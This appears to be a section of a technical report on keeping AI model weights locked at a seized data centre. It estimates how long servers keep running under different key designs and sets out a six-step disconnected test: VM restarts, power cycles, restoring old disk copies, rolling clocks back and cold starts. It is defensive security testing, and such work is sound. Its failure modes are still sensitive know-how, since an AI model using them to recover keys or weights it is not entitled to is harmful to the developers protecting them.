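The figures for the sealed and broker designs are too high if the occupier can't get spare parts. *ReviveMoE* notes that many of the hardware failures IBM reported needed repair by the vendor. If the vendor refused to make repairs and every failure at IBM's rate were permanent, only 54 to 78 percent of the servers would still work after a year. An embargo on parts would then hurt the occupier more than anything the developer could still do about the key.

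### Why three brokers rarely fail together by chance

Suppose each of three memory-only brokers stops once every 556 days and takes *r* days to come back and get the key from another broker. It is down for about *r*/556 of the time. If the brokers fail independently, all three are down for about (*r*/556)³ of the time. Each such period lasts *r*/3 days on average, because it ends when the first of the three comes back. The average time between such periods is therefore

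(*r*/3) / (*r*/556)³ = 556³ / (3*r*²) days.

If a restart takes one day, this is about 57 million days, or 157,000 years. If it takes a week, it is still 3,200 years. A day is slow for an ordinary restart. In an Edgeless Systems example, an operator restarts three Coordinators one after another, about 30 seconds apart.

Real servers often fail together, though. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, Ford, Labelle and colleagues studied a year of failures in Google's storage clusters. They found that 37 percent of server failures came in bursts, with no more than two minutes between one failure and the next. They estimated that only 8 percent would have fallen in bursts if the failures were unrelated. Some bursts followed a power outage, and most large ones involved a rack or several racks.

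A rack at Google failed about once every 10.2 years. Three brokers in one rack would lose the key about that often, roughly 15,000 times as often as calculated for independent failures. A host can avoid this by putting the brokers in different racks, but they still share the building's power supply. Adding a fourth broker does almost nothing, while a separate battery for one of the three would help an occupier far more.

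### A model spread over four servers

If each copy of the model needs four servers, the site runs 250 copies. Suppose a copy stops whenever any of its servers restarts. With a key from abroad, the number of copies left is

250 × e^(−4*t*/264),

or 246 after one day, 159 after 30 days and one after a year. The occupier still has 251 running servers by then, but almost all of them belong to incomplete groups.

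He can run many more complete groups if the approved software lets running servers form new ones. Each server holds a quarter of the weights, so about 63 servers are left for each quarter on average. The scarcest quarter limits the number of complete groups to about 56. A developer that wants a seized site to lose capacity over time should therefore leave regrouping out of the approved software, or require a fresh key release for it.

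A local key removes most of this advantage. With sealed keys or several brokers, a copy stops only for the few minutes its server takes to restart, so the site keeps nearly all 250 copies. With a single broker that holds the key only in memory, an average of 147 copies are left after a year. The same designs fail in a blackout as before.

### Crashes of the model software

The 264-day estimate comes from training runs, and the software that serves a model may crash much more often. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, analyzed 18 weeks of failures in an NVIDIA cluster running about 150 copies of various models. They counted 5,762 restarts, or one per copy every

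150 × 126 / 5,762 ≈ 3.3 days.

The cluster recorded only three episodes in which a GPU needed a reset, so most of these crashes would matter only if the approved software erases the key and any spare copy of the weights after loading. If it does, about 740 of the 1,000 servers would still be running after one day at this crash rate, 50 after ten days and probably none after 30. Erasing the key could shorten the occupier's time from months to weeks, a much larger effect than the training data suggested.

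It would require about 300 key releases a day at the site in normal operation, too many for a person to consider individually. A three-day link failure would leave about 600 servers waiting for a key, compared with 11 if the VMs had kept the key. These rates may not apply elsewhere, because the cluster ran both language and diffusion models, and a few unstable models could account for many of the crashes.

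A feature meant to speed up recovery could also undo the effect. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues built a service that keeps the weights in GPU memory when the model program crashes, so a replacement program can use them without reloading. At least 77 percent of the restarts they recorded seemed suitable for this. If all the others needed a reload, a server would need the key again about once every 14 days. To estimate how long a seized site would last, a developer therefore has to know whether the weights stay in memory after a program crash.

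### What NVIDIA's acceptance tests cover

NVIDIA publishes six failure modes and nine acceptance tests for the confidential VM version of its reference design, and a matching set for the container version. For each failure mode, NVIDIA specifies which component should report the problem and what the message should contain. If the key service is down, for example, the error should name the key, the policy version and the request.

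The first acceptance test checks that an approved VM can get a harmless test key. Seven others check what happens when something is wrong:

- the image isn't an approved one;
- someone has changed the launch settings;
- a GPU isn't in confidential mode;
- collateral is missing or out of date;
- the key service is down or refuses the request;
- the developer has disabled the key;
- someone tries to get in through a debugging or administrator connection.

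The ninth test covers replacing keys and model files. In most of these cases the VM should "fail closed", meaning it stays locked when a check fails or can't finish.

These tests are useful for an overseas key service because they show that a new VM can't start when the service is unavailable and doesn't keep what NVIDIA calls "stale access" after the developer disables a key.

The nine tests reveal much less about a seizure, because they treat an outage of the key service as a fault that someone will repair. The outage test requires an error message that helps the operator restore service. It doesn't require anyone to leave the service down, cut power to the whole site or load an old disk copy to see whether the model comes back. None of the tests involves changing the clock.

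NVIDIA puts the key system for the VM version on the customer's premises, so a seizure might not interrupt it. Even if a site passed all nine tests, an occupier who seized it the next day might still be able to restart every server.

NVIDIA's other pages don't fill this gap. *Limitations and Open Questions* refers readers to a list of limits on container software and server settings. *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* says that the operator's choices about extra copies of Trustee and an external key store are "not covered by the GA release", the version released for general use. The developer and host therefore have to test those choices themselves.

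### Preparing a disconnected test

The developer and host need a small cluster that they can lock up without serious loss, perhaps three model servers with copies of the main site's brokers, key stores and backup system. The encrypted file can contain harmless data instead of real weights. But the image, release rules and storage settings should match the real ones, because settings often create copies of the key that people forget about.

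Testers should run NVIDIA's nine tests first, with the link connected. If an approved VM can't start even then, a VM that stays locked in a later test isn't evidence that the protection works.

Next, the testers should physically unplug the link, because a firewall rule might leave a management network or satellite terminal connected. They should run the steps once with only the developer's services unreachable and once with no outside connection at all, since an occupier may or may not have internet access. Recording the traffic on the remaining cables will help them trace any unexpected key release.

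One server should stay on throughout. If the design has a timer, the server should stop answering prompts at the time limit, and if it continues, the timer doesn't work. Without a timer, the server should keep answering, and if it stops, it probably depends on an outside service that nobody has listed.

### Six steps with the link disconnected

1. **Restart a VM.** The testers should first crash only the model program, which shows whether the VM has kept the key or a copy of the weights. They should then stop and start the whole VM. Verda, a cloud company, warns that its confidential VMs can't reboot from inside, so a tester who tries that might mistake a VM that stays off for one without a key. With a sealed key or a working broker, the restarted VM should unlock the weights. With a key from abroad or a split key, it should stay locked. If the VM unlocks anyway, the image may have saved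 the key to disk, another server may have sent it the weights, or the site may have a fallback key service.

2. **Power-cycle a server.** Someone should pull the plug instead of shutting the server down properly. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* says that the VM cleans up temporary readable files at shutdown, and a sudden power cut skips that step. The result should be the same as for a VM restart. If restarting the VM unlocked the weights but a power cycle doesn't, some other program on the server probably had the key in its memory. An unexpected success suggests a copy of the key on a disk or in the server's TPM.

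3. **Add a server.** The testers should start a server of an approved type that has never received the key, first with blank disks and then with disks from a working server. A local broker should unlock it unless the developer limits the broker to listed processors. Every other design should leave it locked. With sealed keys, even the old disks shouldn't help. If the server unlocks with sealed keys, the image may be using a key that can move between machines, or another server may have passed it the weights. With a broker that has a processor list, a success means that the list isn't working.

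4. **Restore an old disk copy.** Before disconnecting the site, the testers should copy the disks of every server and broker, then have the developer order the site to delete the key. After disconnecting, they should restore all the copies together, since a broker that stayed on might correct the others. With a key from abroad, a split key or a memory-only broker, the disks contain nothing that can unlock the weights by itself. A plain sealed key will work again, which shows that the delete order has no lasting effect. A design with a hardware counter should refuse the old copy, and if it doesn't, an occupier can probably reset its quota too. *CVM-Store* (2026) describes a storage system for confidential VMs that uses a trusted counter service to reject restored and cloned copies. On a seized site, that works only if the occupier can't reset the service. The testers should also try an older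 version of the approved image. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to "preserve rollback values" after an image update, and a broker that still accepts those values may release the key to a version with known flaws.

5. **Set the clock back.** If the key has an expiry date, the developer can issue a test key that lasts an hour. After it expires, the testers should set the host's clock and the site's time server back two hours and restart the VM and any broker. The weights should stay locked. If they unlock, the software trusts a clock that an occupier would control. Where the key has no expiry date, changing the clock shouldn't give a different result from an ordinary restart. The testers can also set the clock forward past the expiry date of the stored collateral. If a local broker still releases the key, it accepts expired files, and the developer can't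 count on them to stop an occupier.

6. **Cold-start the cluster.** The testers should switch off every server, broker and HSM, including those on batteries, and wait an hour before turning everything back on. Servers with sealed keys and a sealed broker should recover without help. The other designs should stay locked. If a memory-only broker recovers, someone has left a copy of the key on a disk, the broker can get it from an HSM that activates itself, or another broker is still running on a battery that nobody found.

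If a model site's key is split, the testers should also check during the cold start how many shares are needed that day and where their holders keep them. Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* explains that a five-node network running CCF, a system that runs a shared database in several enclaves, can lose two nodes and continue. If it loses more, operators can restart it from the files on disk, but the private records stay locked until enough members submit recovery shares. Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares* says that the members can change the required number at any time.

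The same applies to recovery secrets for a broker. Edgeless Systems offers an option for MarbleRun that requires several parties to each upload their own secret. This stops an occupier only if at least one party is out of his reach and refuses.

An unexpected success in any of these steps proves that the site can get the key or the weights by itself. A server that stays locked shows only that the software didn't find a key where it looked. The testers should therefore give the local administrators a day to restart the cluster with anything in the building, including laptops, backups and the contents of the safe. They should repeat the tests after every change to the image, the key service or the backup system, and especially after a long outage, when someone may have added a shortcut to make the next one easier to handle.
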